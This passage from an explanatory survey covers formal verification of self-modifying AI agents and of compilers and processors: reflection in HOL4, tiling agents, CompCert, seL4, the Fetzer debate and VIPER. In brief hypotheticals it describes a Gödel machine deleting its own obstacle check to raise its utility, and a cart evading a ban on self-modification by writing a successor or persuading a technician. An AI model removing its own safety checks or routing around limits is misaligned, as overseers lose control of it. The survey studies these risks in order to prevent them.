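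Like the theorems about AIXI, those about the Gödel machine concern utility, not safety. If a Gödel machine controlled a cart and its utility function counted only deliveries, it would delete the obstacle check if it proved that doing so would increase deliveries.

Building a Gödel machine would mean writing true axioms for an entire computer. The claim of optimal speed is asymptotic and holds only where the machine can prove a speed-up useful, so a machine that finds no such proof runs its initial program indefinitely. The successor problem also returns whenever the rewritten program will act on proofs that the current one has not seen. Although the axioms describe the hardware, Orseau and Ring argue that a Gödel machine as currently defined can neither predict nor control how its actions affect the device that runs it. A protocol could let outsiders submit new code with a proof that it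 helps, but Orseau and Ring regard this as a restricted form of outside modification.

### A logic inside itself

Engineers can use an answer to the successor problem only if a proof assistant can check it. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built part of such an answer in the HOL4 proof assistant. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which allows statements about all functions and sets as well as all numbers. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted theorems of the form "if φ is provable, then φ", which logicians call reflection principles.

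The construction uses two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic that HOL4 itself works in. Inner HOL is a description of that logic written as data inside outer HOL, so that outer HOL can prove theorems about what inner HOL can prove. For example, the number *x* + 1 in outer HOL corresponds to a tree of symbols in inner HOL that spells out "*x* + 1".

Kumar and others had already proved a soundness theorem, which states that every formula provable in inner HOL is true in all models of inner HOL. A model assigns meanings to the symbols so that the axioms are true. This is not yet reflection, because a model might give "Safe" a different meaning from the one it has in outer HOL, and a proof of "the cart is Safe" could then establish something irrelevant.

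Fallenstein and Kumar close this gap with certificate theorems. Each one proves that the model's meaning for an expression's tree of symbols matches the value of the real expression. For "*x* + 1", the model assigns to the tree the object that represents the actual number *x* + 1. Their software generates each certificate from the smallest parts of an expression upwards, assuming at first that every constant and type has its intended meaning in the model. It then replays the definitions of outer HOL inside inner HOL, one at a time, and constructs a model in which nearly all these assumptions provably hold. The software has about 1,800 lines, with another 1,000 lines of proof script. A bug in it could not make HOL4's kernel accept a false certificate.

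The remaining ingredient is a model large enough to hold all of inner HOL, and HOL cannot prove that one exists. If it could, it would prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size of infinity that is out of reach from below. Nobody can get to it by taking all the subsets of a smaller set, or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Under this assumption, and provided HOL's basic infinite type is smaller than that cardinal, HOL4 proves that

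if inner HOL proves "Safe(*t*, 0) for all *t*", then Safe(*t*, 0) holds for all *t*.

The method works for any statement that doesn't mention the large collection of sets. It even works for false statements, where the theorem amounts to showing that inner HOL cannot prove them. Löb's theorem causes no contradiction, because the proof in inner HOL cannot use the large-cardinal assumption.

### Proofs for repeated replacement

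That restriction becomes a problem if a system replaces itself more than once. Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install a new version of itself. Suppose it accepts any new version that comes with a proof of safety, even if the new version changes the rules for accepting later ones. The designers assume one inaccessible cardinal to conclude from its proof that the first replacement is safe. The same assumption is needed to conclude that the second is safe, but the first replacement's safety proof was not allowed to use it. If the designers assume two nested inaccessible cardinals, that proof can assume one, but each replacement again leaves one fewer to assume.

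A technique called model polymorphism gets round this. Fallenstein and Soares had set it out in a technical report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, announced in its *New report* (2015). Write LCA(*t*) for the assumption that there are *t* nested inaccessible cardinals, and let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, along with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for *t* updates. The system installs *v* only with a proof in inner HOL that

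for every *t*, LCA(*t*) implies Safe(*t*, *v*).

Suppose the designers assume LCA(3) and want to show that the initial version stays safe for three updates. They have already verified everything in that version except the update mechanism, so they must still show that any version it installs will be safe for two more updates. LCA(3) guarantees a model of inner HOL in which LCA(2) is true. The proof that came with the new version covers every *t*, including 2, so Safe(2, *v*) is true in that model. The certificate theorems then imply that Safe(2, *v*) is also true of the real version. The new version can use the same argument with LCA(2) to approve its own successor.

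The number of available cardinals still drops by one at each update, but so does the number of updates left to cover. The proofs are about an unspecified *t*, so no version contains a counter that runs out, and every version can require the same kind of proof from the next.

To cover any number of updates, the designers must assume LCA(*t*) for every *t*. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this would follow from the existence of a still larger infinity, a Mahlo cardinal, which set theorists quite often assume. The assumption becomes part of the trusted base, along with those about brakes and processors, but no measurement could test it.

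HOL4 has checked the reflection theorems, so a machine can carry out the reasoning needed to approve an unlimited series of replacements. But the operating system is only an illustration, and nobody ran an update. Safe stands for any relation between two quantities, and the paper's only concrete definition of it is *v* ≠ *t* + 1. The work includes no agent, no source code for an update mechanism and no model of a processor. If an update also replaced the cart's chip, Safe would have to describe the new chip.

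Fallenstein and Kumar left building a working self-modifying system to future research, and MIRI's *New paper* named toy models of agents inside HOL as the next goal. MIRI said the project was partly meant to find out where the engineering difficulties lie, because theory alone can be misleading about them. HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types of object, caused the most important difficulty that theory had not made obvious.

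The definition of Safe works for rules about things that must never happen. If a cart ever hits a wall, it does so after a finite number of updates, so a proof for every *t* rules out a collision. But a cart that puts off charging forever breaks no such rule after any finite number of updates. Proving that an agent will eventually do something therefore requires a further argument that rules out procrastination.

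### Fixing the update mechanism

Designers can avoid repeated reflection by keeping one part of the system fixed. In Fallenstein and Kumar's simpler version of the operating system, an update needs a proof that the new version is safe until the next update. The system also checks that the new version either leaves the update mechanism unchanged or removes it. The designers verify the proof checker and establish reflection for its logic once. Every later version inherits the same checker, so the successor problem doesn't arise.

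The drawback is that the system can never improve the checker or adopt a stronger logic. This hardly matters for a cart, since a better route planner doesn't need new axioms. It matters more to people who expect an AI system to redesign itself through many generations. A reader commenting on *Seeking collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on self-modifying agents, argued that a "fixed meta level" might make safety easier to prove and still allow a very powerful AI beneath it.

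A proof checker can also be replaced, within limits. Milawa, an existing theorem prover, will replace its entire proof checker if given a proof that the new one accepts only statements the old one could also prove. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the old checker doesn't have to establish that its own proofs are true. People who trust the old checker can then trust the new one, which may be much faster but can't prove anything the old one couldn't.

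An update rule for agents could work the same way. The cart would install a new planner if it could prove that the planner acts only when T proves the action safe, which is step 1 of the argument above. The cart never has to prove that T is reliable, because its designers decided to rely on T. The obstacle therefore applies mainly to agents that must justify a successor by their own general standard for actions, and much less to machines that follow an update rule people chose.

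Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes working software that goes further. It is a stack of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which each level can change how the level below it works. A change takes effect only if the kernel of the Lean proof assistant verifies a proof that programs which already worked still give the same results. One accepted change lets a number be applied like a function that multiplies itself by its arguments, so "2 applied to 3 and 4" gives 24, while 1 + 2 is still 3. The software rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it. The rule for accepting changes can also be changed, subject to a check one level up. The guarantee covers only what programs compute and doesn't involve an environment or objective, and Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection among the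 open questions.

A complete ban on self-modification is hard to state because an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between an agent preserving its goals and building a successor that shares them. A cart that is forbidden to edit its own code might still write a program for another cart or persuade a technician to install an update. Read-only memory blocks direct editing but not these other routes, so the specification has to cover them or the cart must lack the means to use them.

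### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Another approach is to look for agents that would not want to remove their own safeguards. A set of properties is said to "tile" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. The early results, which used logical proof, covered only limited decision rules. The main example is the satisficer, which accepts any action it can prove is good enough. A discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* adds the meliorizer, which looks for improvements on a fallback policy, and notes that neither is a true maximiser.

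Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, turned to agents that maximise expected utility, because Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, taking the action they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the outset. For this version, they need only assume that the environment is fair, meaning that utility depends on how the agent behaves and not on how it thinks. This excludes environments like Orseau and Ring's, which punish an agent for its code. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

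This kind of trust is unrealistic because the agent has already worked out everything it will ever do. A more demanding theorem covers an agent that makes each decision as it comes and knows only the rule it will use for later ones. The theorem lets a self-modification change only the response to one observation. It also requires the agent's estimate of the value of its future choice to be at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned research notes, tries to relax this requirement. In the notes, an error in the estimate adds directly to the possible advantage of self-modification, so the result is useful only if the error shrinks as the agent learns.

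Even if all its assumptions held, the theorem would not make a cart safe. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself may still do so when it is indifferent. Tiling also preserves an agent's objective even if that objective is faulty. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and expect even the next, more realistic theorems to be "woefully unrealistic". They also leave the hardware out of their description of the agent, provided it can be relied on to run the software faithfully.

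## Can a proof about a program be carried down to the processor?

A theorem about an agent's program usually assumes that the machine runs the program faithfully. Engineers can prove much of this assumption. A verified compiler comes with a proof that its output does only what the source program allows, and a verified processor comes with a proof that its circuits carry out instructions as their formal description requires. In at least one case, researchers have proved a single theorem that covers a compiler, a processor and an application. But some properties of a source program don't carry down to the processor, including several that theorems about agents rely on.

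### From a rule to an algorithm

Refinement is possible because the higher-level description leaves choices open. Suppose the cart's abstract rule is "take the fastest route that the model predicts to be safe". A search with a time limit sometimes returns the second-fastest route, which breaks the rule, so the search doesn't refine it. If the designers loosen the rule to "take any route that the model predicts to be safe", the search does refine it. The proof about walls still holds because it didn't depend on the route being the fastest.

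Without a refinement proof, a program can depart from its formal description unnoticed. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) found that such gaps are common in distributed systems, in which several computers work together. For example, ZooKeeper is a program that helps such computers coordinate. To run faster, its code splits an action that is a single step in the protocol's description into several concurrent operations. Checking the description can't reveal a bug that appears only when these operations overlap.

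### What a verified compiler guarantees

A proof about a compiler covers every program the compiler translates. An observable behaviour of a program is an ordered record of everything the program reads from and sends to the outside world, together with whether and how the program ends. For the cart, the inputs are rangefinder readings and the outputs are motor commands. Beh(S) is the set of observable behaviours of a source program S, and Beh(C) is the set for the compiled code C.

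The obvious requirement is that the two sets be equal. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, a paper about the CompCert compiler for the C language, explains why this is too strict. C lets a compiler choose the order in which it evaluates some expressions, so the compiled code may have fewer behaviours than the source. An optimiser may also remove a division by zero whose result the program never uses, in which case the compiled code keeps running where the source program would crash. The theorem is therefore

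if S has no undefined behaviour, then Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(S).

A C program has undefined behaviour when it performs an operation that C gives no meaning to, such as reading past the end of an array. If any sequence of readings could make the cart's program do this, the theorem doesn't apply to the program. A proof about the source therefore has to rule out undefined behaviour as well as unsafe commands.

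Let Σ be the set of acceptable behaviours. If the cart's engineers prove that Beh(S) ⊆ Σ, then Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(S) ⊆ Σ, so the compiled code is acceptable too. The compiler's developers don't need to know what Σ is, so the same theorem works for a cart and an aircraft. The theorem also doesn't require the compiler to succeed, and Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified even though it would be useless.

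### A simulation proof in three lines

The usual way to prove the theorem is by simulation, which means matching each step of the source program with steps of the compiled code. Suppose the cart runs this program:

```
1.  d = read_rangefinder();
2.  limit = 20 + 30;
3.  set_motor(d > limit);
```

The last line sends 1 (drive) if the nearest obstacle is more than 50 centimetres away, and 0 (brake) otherwise. A compiler could do the addition in advance and keep everything in one processor register, *r*:

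```
A.  r = read_rangefinder
B.  r = (r > 50)
C.  set_motor(r)
```

The proof starts with a relation that says when a state of the source program matches a state of the machine code.

| Next source line | Next machine instruction | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None |
| 2 | B | *r* = *d* |
| 3 | B | *r* = *d* and *limit* = 50 |
| Finished | Finished | None |

It then shows that every source line leads from one pair of matching states to another.

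1. Line 1 and instruction A receive the same reading, so *r* = *d* afterwards. Both records gain the same entry.
2. Line 2 sets *limit* to 50. The machine code does nothing, so *r* still equals *d*, and neither record changes.
3. Line 3 compares *d* with *limit* and sends the result. Instruction B compares *r* with 50, which gives the same result, and C sends it. Both records gain the same command.

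Instruction B overwrites the distance. This is harmless because the source program never uses *d* again, so the relation no longer requires *r* = *d*. CompCert's proof for assigning variables to registers likewise requires a register to match a variable only while the program might still read that variable.

So far the argument shows that the machine code can do whatever the source program does. The theorem needs the converse, that the machine code does only what the source program can do. This follows because the machine code can behave in only one way for any given sequence of readings. For programs with loops, the proof must also show that the machine code can't stay at the same point forever while the source program keeps running, as happens briefly at line 2.

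According to CompCert's manual, the compiler works in 15 passes, each with its own proof of this kind. The inclusions for the passes combine into one for the whole compiler. Some algorithms are hard to verify directly, such as the one that assigns variables to registers. In CompCert, unverified code produces the assignment, and a small verified checker tests that no two variables in use at the same time have the same register. If the check fails, compilation stops. Leroy shows that an unverified compiler with a verified checker gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler.

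### From the CLI stack to a single theorem

In 1989, researchers at Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI), a company in Texas, published machine-checked proofs for a stack consisting of a compiler for a simple language, an assembler and a microprocessor design. Each layer's proof relied on the proof for the layer below. The work showed that proofs could be linked in this way, but only for a small language and a processor the researchers had designed themselves.

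The CompCert compiler extended the method to a language that engineers already used for critical software. Leroy's 2009 paper describes about three person-years of work and about 42,000 lines in the Coq proof assistant (now called Rocq). The compiler made up 14 per cent of the lines and the correctness proof 76 per cent. In a small set of benchmarks, programs compiled with CompCert were on average 12 per cent slower than those compiled with GCC, a widely used compiler, at its second optimisation level. CompCert originally produced code for PowerPC processors and now also supports ARM, x86 and RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. According to its manual, about 90 per cent of the compiler's algorithms have proofs. Assembling and linking, the last steps before a program can run, are still unverified.

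The seL4 team proved that the C code of their operating-system kernel refines an abstract description of what the kernel should do. They finished in 2009 after about 20 person-years of work, including building their tools, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long. They later extended the result to machine code by checking that the particular binary GCC produced matched the C program, rather than verifying GCC itself.

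CompCert's developers wrote the verified parts of the compiler as functions in Coq's logic. To run them, they rely on software that prints the functions as an OCaml program, and then on the OCaml compiler. *Proof-Producing Synthesis of ML from Higher-Order Logic* (Myreen and Owens, 2012) quotes the logician John Harrison, who called this kind of step from logic to program "a glaring leap of faith". The function is a mathematical object and the program is a series of operations, even though the two can look almost identical.

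Their software, built in the HOL4 proof assistant, translates a function into a dialect of ML and proves a theorem, called a certificate, that the program computes the same results as the function. Like Fallenstein and Kumar's software, it builds each certificate from the smallest parts up. To translate a function that adds 5 to its input, it first proves that the code `5` produces the number 5 and that the code `n` produces the value of *n*. From these it proves that `n+5` produces *n* + 5, and then that the whole ML function matches the one in logic. For a function that calls itself, it uses an induction rule that HOL4 derived when it accepted the function's definition. Some functions have no sensible value for certain inputs. For example, a program that takes the first item of a list raises an error if the list is empty, so its certificate holds only for non-empty lists.

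A cart could use this method to rank its routes. HOL4's library already contained a proof that its quicksort function returns the same items in sorted order. Together with the certificate, this proof shows that the ML program always finishes and returns a correctly sorted list, although the library proof wasn't written with this use in mind. The dialect, which Myreen and Owens later named CakeML, has integers of unlimited size, like those in logic, so proofs need no condition about numbers growing too large. Myreen and Owens (2014) also translated the 500-line proof kernel of another proof assistant, HOL Light, in *Proof-producing translation of higher-order logic into pure and stateful ML*. In the same year, Kumar and colleagues published a verified compiler for CakeML, which extends the chain from logic to machine code.

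In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) cover all these layers with one theorem. Their device switches a light on or off when it receives network packets. They proved in Coq that its application, device drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor work correctly as a whole. They note that earlier stacks had restricted how the application interacts with the outside world, used made-up, simplified instruction sets, or used unrealistic input and output.

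A joint theorem also shortens the list of things people have to trust. With a verified compiler alone, the compiled program is correct only if the processor follows the compiler's model of its instructions. If a second proof shows that the processor's design follows the same model, the final theorem doesn't need to mention the model. Even if the model departs from the official RISC-V manual, the device still works, because the compiler and processor both follow the model. People still have to trust the specification at the top, the description of the circuits at the bottom, and the proof checker.

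### Bugs at the joints

Compiler tests show how much difference verification makes in practice. Csmith generates random C programs, which testers compile with several compilers to see whether the results agree. Yang and colleagues, who created Csmith, reported more than 325 bugs in a study quoted in CompCert's manual. They found that every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

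Csmith at first found bugs in CompCert too. One function compared −1 with a value that was always 0 or 1, and the compiled code wrongly treated −1 as the larger. That bug and five like it were in an unverified part of the compiler that prepared C programs for the verified passes. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of that part. Two other bugs produced PowerPC instructions containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because CompCert's model of the processor didn't include the limit. The assembler rejected these instructions, so they never ran. By early 2011, after six CPU-years of testing, Csmith could no longer find any wrong-code errors in the version then under development.

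Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined where errors could still get in. People have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally exploit one without inspection or testing revealing it. They also discuss the interface between Coq and the OCaml code it calls. In Coq, as in mathematics, a function always returns the same result for the same input. Suppose a programmer links a Coq function *f* to OCaml code that returns 1 on the first call, 2 on the second, and so on. Coq can prove that two calls to *f* with the same input return equal results, but in the running program the results differ. A cart would have this fault if its proof treated the distance as fixed within each cycle but the sensor driver took a new measurement at every call.

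*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports bugs in similar places. The study found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking verified parts to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that a client's whole request would arrive in one piece, and the server crashed when it didn't |
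| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tool could accept incorrect programs if it ran with incompatible libraries |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't guarantee that a server would carry out a duplicated request only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Some of the bugs were serious. In Chapar, a duplicated network packet could make an old value overwrite a newer one, because the verified algorithm assumed a reliable network but the code used an unreliable one. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the name of a data item, which made the server return wrong values for other items.

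Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on their study and searched specifically for protocol bugs, but found none. Mature unverified systems have many such bugs, so this is good evidence that the proofs worked. The sample is small, though, and the study concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have missed faults in other things the proofs assume. The bugs it did find were in interface code and specifications that typically came to only a few hundred lines, so engineers can direct their tests there. A testing toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built for this purpose detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Erbsen and colleagues instead proved the components on both sides of each interface against the same description of it, so the proof fails if the two sides make different assumptions.

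### What survives compilation

The inclusion Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(S) preserves any rule that can be checked one behaviour at a time, such as "never send a drive command when the latest reading is 50 centimetres or less". Rules about what must eventually happen also carry over in CompCert, because a behaviour includes whether the program ends or runs for ever.

Whether a cart hits a wall depends on when its commands arrive as well as what they are, but CompCert's definition of observable behaviour leaves out execution time and memory use. Suppose the proof that a cart avoids walls assumes that a brake command follows within 10 milliseconds of a reading, but the compiled code takes 300 milliseconds. A cart moving at 2 metres per second travels 60 centimetres in that time and hits a wall that was 50 centimetres away. The collision doesn't appear in the program's record of readings and commands, which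 is exactly what the source program allows. Engineers therefore need a separate proof of how long the machine code can take on the processor that will run it. They also need to show that the program can't run out of memory.

Secrecy is harder to preserve because it involves comparing several behaviours. Suppose the cart sometimes carries a valuable parcel, and thieves can see the cart's status light. The source description allows the implementation to make the light either green or blue.

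| Parcel | Colours the source allows | Colour the compiled code shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Green or blue | Green |
| Valuable | Green or blue | Blue |

A thief who knows only the source description can't learn anything for certain from the light, because either colour is possible with either parcel. The compiled code always shows a colour that the source allows, so it is a correct refinement, but the light now reveals what the cart is carrying. The same freedom that let the route search refine a looser rule allows this leak. The seL4 team proved secrecy as a separate theorem, and they first had to remove such choices from their abstract description. Their theorem doesn't cover what a program could learn by timing another. A compiler can also create timing leaks, for example by adding a shortcut for ordinary parcels to a calculation that always took the same time. Researchers have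 proved that a modified version of CompCert avoids this for programs written to a strict set of rules.

Inclusion doesn't preserve probabilities either. Suppose the source program makes random choices that lead to a crash once in a million trips. Its set of behaviours contains both "arrives" and "crashes". Compiled code that crashes on every trip has only the behaviour "crashes", which is in that set, so the inclusion holds. If an arrival is worth 100 points and a crash nothing, the expected score drops from 99.9999 to zero. Inclusion alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a limit on the probability of failure, like Nayebi's for corrigible agents, still holds for the machine code.

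One remedy is to treat random numbers as inputs, like readings from the rangefinder. If the readings and random numbers together determine everything the source program does, the compiled code has only one allowed behaviour for each sequence of inputs. It crashes on exactly the same sequences as the source program, so the probability of a crash stays at one in a million, provided the random numbers have the distribution that the proof assumes. The same approach prevents the leak through the colour of the light, because the source program would have to specify how to choose the colour, and its secrecy proof would cover that choice.

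The definitions of agents that maximise expected utility use exact real numbers, but computers usually round. If rounding ever changes the choice of route, the program isn't a refinement of the abstract agent, so it needs a proven bound on its error, like any other approximation.

### Verified stacks in 2026

Recent work has extended proofs about machine code to larger systems. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system. They proved their theorem about the bytes of the finished program, so the result does not depend on trusting the compiler. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which become 8,725 RISC-V instructions. The hardware model includes eight processor cores running at once, a disk that writes directly to memory, and power failures at any moment. The proof, most of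 it for the kernel, has about 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of the kernel's source code. AI agents helped write it, and the project took 102 days.

Their main theorem concerns what appears on the screen. For example, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can respond only with "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. The theorem covers the kernel and several ordinary programs together, so it could not have been proved if any of them had a bug that could change this output. While working on the proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

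The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will ever respond, so a computer that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in a simulator to confirm that it produces output. They haven't proved that one program can't leak data to another. An agent running on this system would have a kernel that other programs can't corrupt, but there would be no proof that the agent would get processor time or that its data would stay secret.

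Unlike the theorem of Erbsen and colleagues, this one stops at a model of the processor. It relies on the official formal description of RISC-V, in which Kaashoek and Zeldovich found and fixed a bug. It also assumes limits on how much the processor cores can reorder their accesses to shared memory, so it doesn't apply to chips that allow more reordering.

In *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V*, Kan and Ertel (2026) work on the link between compilers and processors. The official description of RISC-V is written in Sail, and the software that translates it into Rocq is unverified. Kan and Ertel wrote their own description directly in Rocq and proved 131 lemmas about how the instructions behave. They also ran the official RISC-V tests on a simulator generated from their description and found places where they had misread the standard.

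Three small case studies then connected this description to software and hardware. The first proved that RISC-V code for a pattern of array access matches a program in the intermediate language of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. The second proved that the design of an arithmetic unit correctly carries out a whole class of integer instructions. The third concerned compilers that swap neighbouring instructions so that the processor can merge them. Swapping is often harmless, but it changes the result when an instruction calculates an address from its own position in the program. The method distinguishes harmless swaps from those that change the result.

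These case studies are still far from a proof about a complete compiler and processor. None of the stacks described here has a proof that extends to the circuits of a commercial multi-core chip. For now, an engineer who wants an unbroken proof from source code to processor design has to run the cart's safety-critical code on a small, simple processor.

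## What can the physical machine do that the proof leaves out?

Suppose the cart's makers prove everything correct from its source code down to the design of a small processor. The cart still runs on a chip manufactured from that design, and the proof covers only the design. In the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists argued over how much this matters, and a dispute about a British microprocessor soon gave the argument commercial consequences. Engineers have since measured several ways real chips depart from their formal models.

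### Smith and the rising moon

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The people who assessed the alarm disbelieved it, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asked whether a correctness proof for the station's software would have prevented the alarm, and saw no reason to think so. The software was correct according to its designers' model, but the model was too simple.

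Smith's argument applies to any program. Designers start from a model that includes only some details of the world. Some traffic lights, for example, detect vehicles by their metal and miss bicycles, which contain too little. The designers write the specification and the program in the model's terms. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree, which Smith would call "relative consistency" rather than correctness. Logicians have an exact theory of how a description relates to a model, but Smith knew of no theory of how a model relates to the world. The machine acts in the world, where the omitted details still have effects.

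In Smith's view, a simulator doesn't solve the problem, because its programmers also work from a model. Only real use tests the model, and people can learn from it only if they survive the mistakes. Smith was writing about missile defence, where he hoped a real test would never happen.

Smith also argued that real software is too large to verify, but that argument has weakened. He put the limit of verification at programs of several hundred lines, and the xv6 operating system, which now has a proof, is far larger. The argument about models applies to programs of any size, and the xv6 proof still relies on a model of the processor.

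### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer went further. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, concluded that a completely reliable, general method of guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". The logician Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, sets out the argument in three steps, which he took from a letter by three of Fetzer's critics:

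1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee by mathematics how a program will perform.
2. Mathematics can provide such guarantees for algorithms, which are abstract and which no machine can execute, but not for programs, which machines do execute.
3. Attempts to guarantee the reliability of programs therefore achieve little and may do much harm.

Fetzer accepted this summary, provided that the first step described what supporters of verification believed. His reason for the second step was that a running program is a physical process, and people can learn how a physical process behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty.

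Ten researchers attacked the first step in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and complaining that he cited nobody who had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer named the computer scientists Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra in his published reply. Hoare had written that one could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. Richard Dudley, a reader of Barwise's article, pointed out that Barwise had left out Hoare's qualification, "in any given environment". Barwise answered that an environment could be either the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. If Hoare meant the physical surroundings, Fetzer's objection succeeds. If he meant the description, the deduction is possible but only as useful as the description is accurate.

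Fetzer's critics also disputed the second step. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a short counterexample. If a specification is true whatever happens, a single step of logic proves that any program meets it, including one running on real hardware. This refutes the claim that verification is literally impossible, but such a proof gives no useful information about the machine. The critics who wrote the letter that Barwise summarised gave a more substantial reply. They admitted that physical logic gates don't always behave like their mathematical counterparts, but considered the difference too small to matter. They argued that denying any useful relation between the two would mean denying that physics is possible.

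Barwise thought both sides of the debate over program verification risked confusing a model with the thing it describes, a mistake he called the Fallacy of Identification. He regarded verification as ordinary applied mathematics with unusually good models, since people build computers and understand them fairly well. He expected far more trouble from models of a computer's users and surroundings.

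Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who would give up testing. Even the developers of seL4 test how fast it runs, whether its interface is what they intended, and any code that their proof assumes is correct. But Paulson also warns against relying on tests alone. After driving a car for an hour, a driver can predict how it will climb a hill, but a computer that has worked well in tests can still fail under one very specific and apparently irrelevant condition.

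Fetzer later protested that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. That leaves little disagreement about what a proof can establish. The third step of his argument still doesn't follow, because a prediction can be valuable without being certain. The bug studies of CompCert and of verified distributed systems suggest that proofs improve real programs. Engineers still have to measure how reliable a particular chip is.

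### VIPER

Both Fetzer and the ten researchers cited Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge who was trying to verify a microprocessor called VIPER. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), part of the British Ministry of Defence, had designed VIPER for uses such as aircraft and nuclear plant control. RSRE kept the design simple, with few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and made the processor stop if it detected an error. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn explains what the proofs covered.

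| Description of VIPER | What it contains | Evidence when Cohn wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | The effect of each instruction on memory and visible registers | None needed, since this was the specification |
| Major state level | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | A complete proof that it matches the top level |
| Block model | Units such as the decoder, arithmetic unit and memory, and the signals between them | A proof of what each instruction does in this model, but no completed comparison with the top level |
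| Gate level | The logic circuit | Simulation by RSRE, with no formal proof |

*A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987) reported the only complete proof, which covered the first two levels. Both descriptions used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not check whether VIPER could add. The analysis of the block model covered arithmetic and took several million inference steps. It assumed that nobody reset the processor during an instruction and that its time-out never triggered, because the top level described neither event.

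Cohn found small errors in the top two descriptions, but the chips didn't have them. The manufacturers had apparently worked from different documents, and production had begun before her project did. This weakened the case for the proof, because if the chips didn't reproduce the verified description's errors, there is little reason to think they reproduced its correct features. Cohn also discovered that she had swapped two signal names when she translated RSRE's block diagram into logic. By then she had derived plausible results from the faulty version.

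Promotional material for VIPER claimed "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification, and another advertisement claimed such a proof for the gate-level design. Cohn thought the first claim might just be loosely worded, since nobody can prove anything about a physical chip, but she thought the second could be called false. She warned that such claims could lead to catastrophe if people took them to mean that the design could not fail.

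The two sides partly disagreed about what counts as a proof. Cohn required a sequence of valid inferences in an explicit logic. RSRE believed its simulation method was sound, meaning it would never accept a wrong circuit, although the method depended heavily on human care. An automatic tool later confirmed most of the gate-level design of a newer version. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, concluded that the controversy revealed fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". But a looser definition would not have justified the advertisement, because the comparison of the block model with the top level was still unfinished. Brock and Hunt (1991), of CLI, examined the claim and found insufficient evidence that anyone had proved the gate level correct against the top level.

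Charter Technologies, which had marketed VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991 but went into liquidation before a court could hear the case. As a result, no judge ruled on what a seller must prove before calling a chip verified.

### Memory that changes without a write

More proof could have closed most of VIPER's gaps, because they were between different descriptions of the design. Gaps between the lowest-level description and the physical chip, such as the one Rowhammer exploits, need a different kind of evidence.

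Most working memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes each cell, typically every 64 milliseconds. The cells lie in rows, and opening one row to read it slightly disturbs the charges in its neighbours. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same rows so often between refreshes that a bit in a neighbouring row flips. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules and caused errors in 110 of them, in some cases with only 139,000 reads. The following year, Google researchers showed that an ordinary program could use the effect to take control of a computer.

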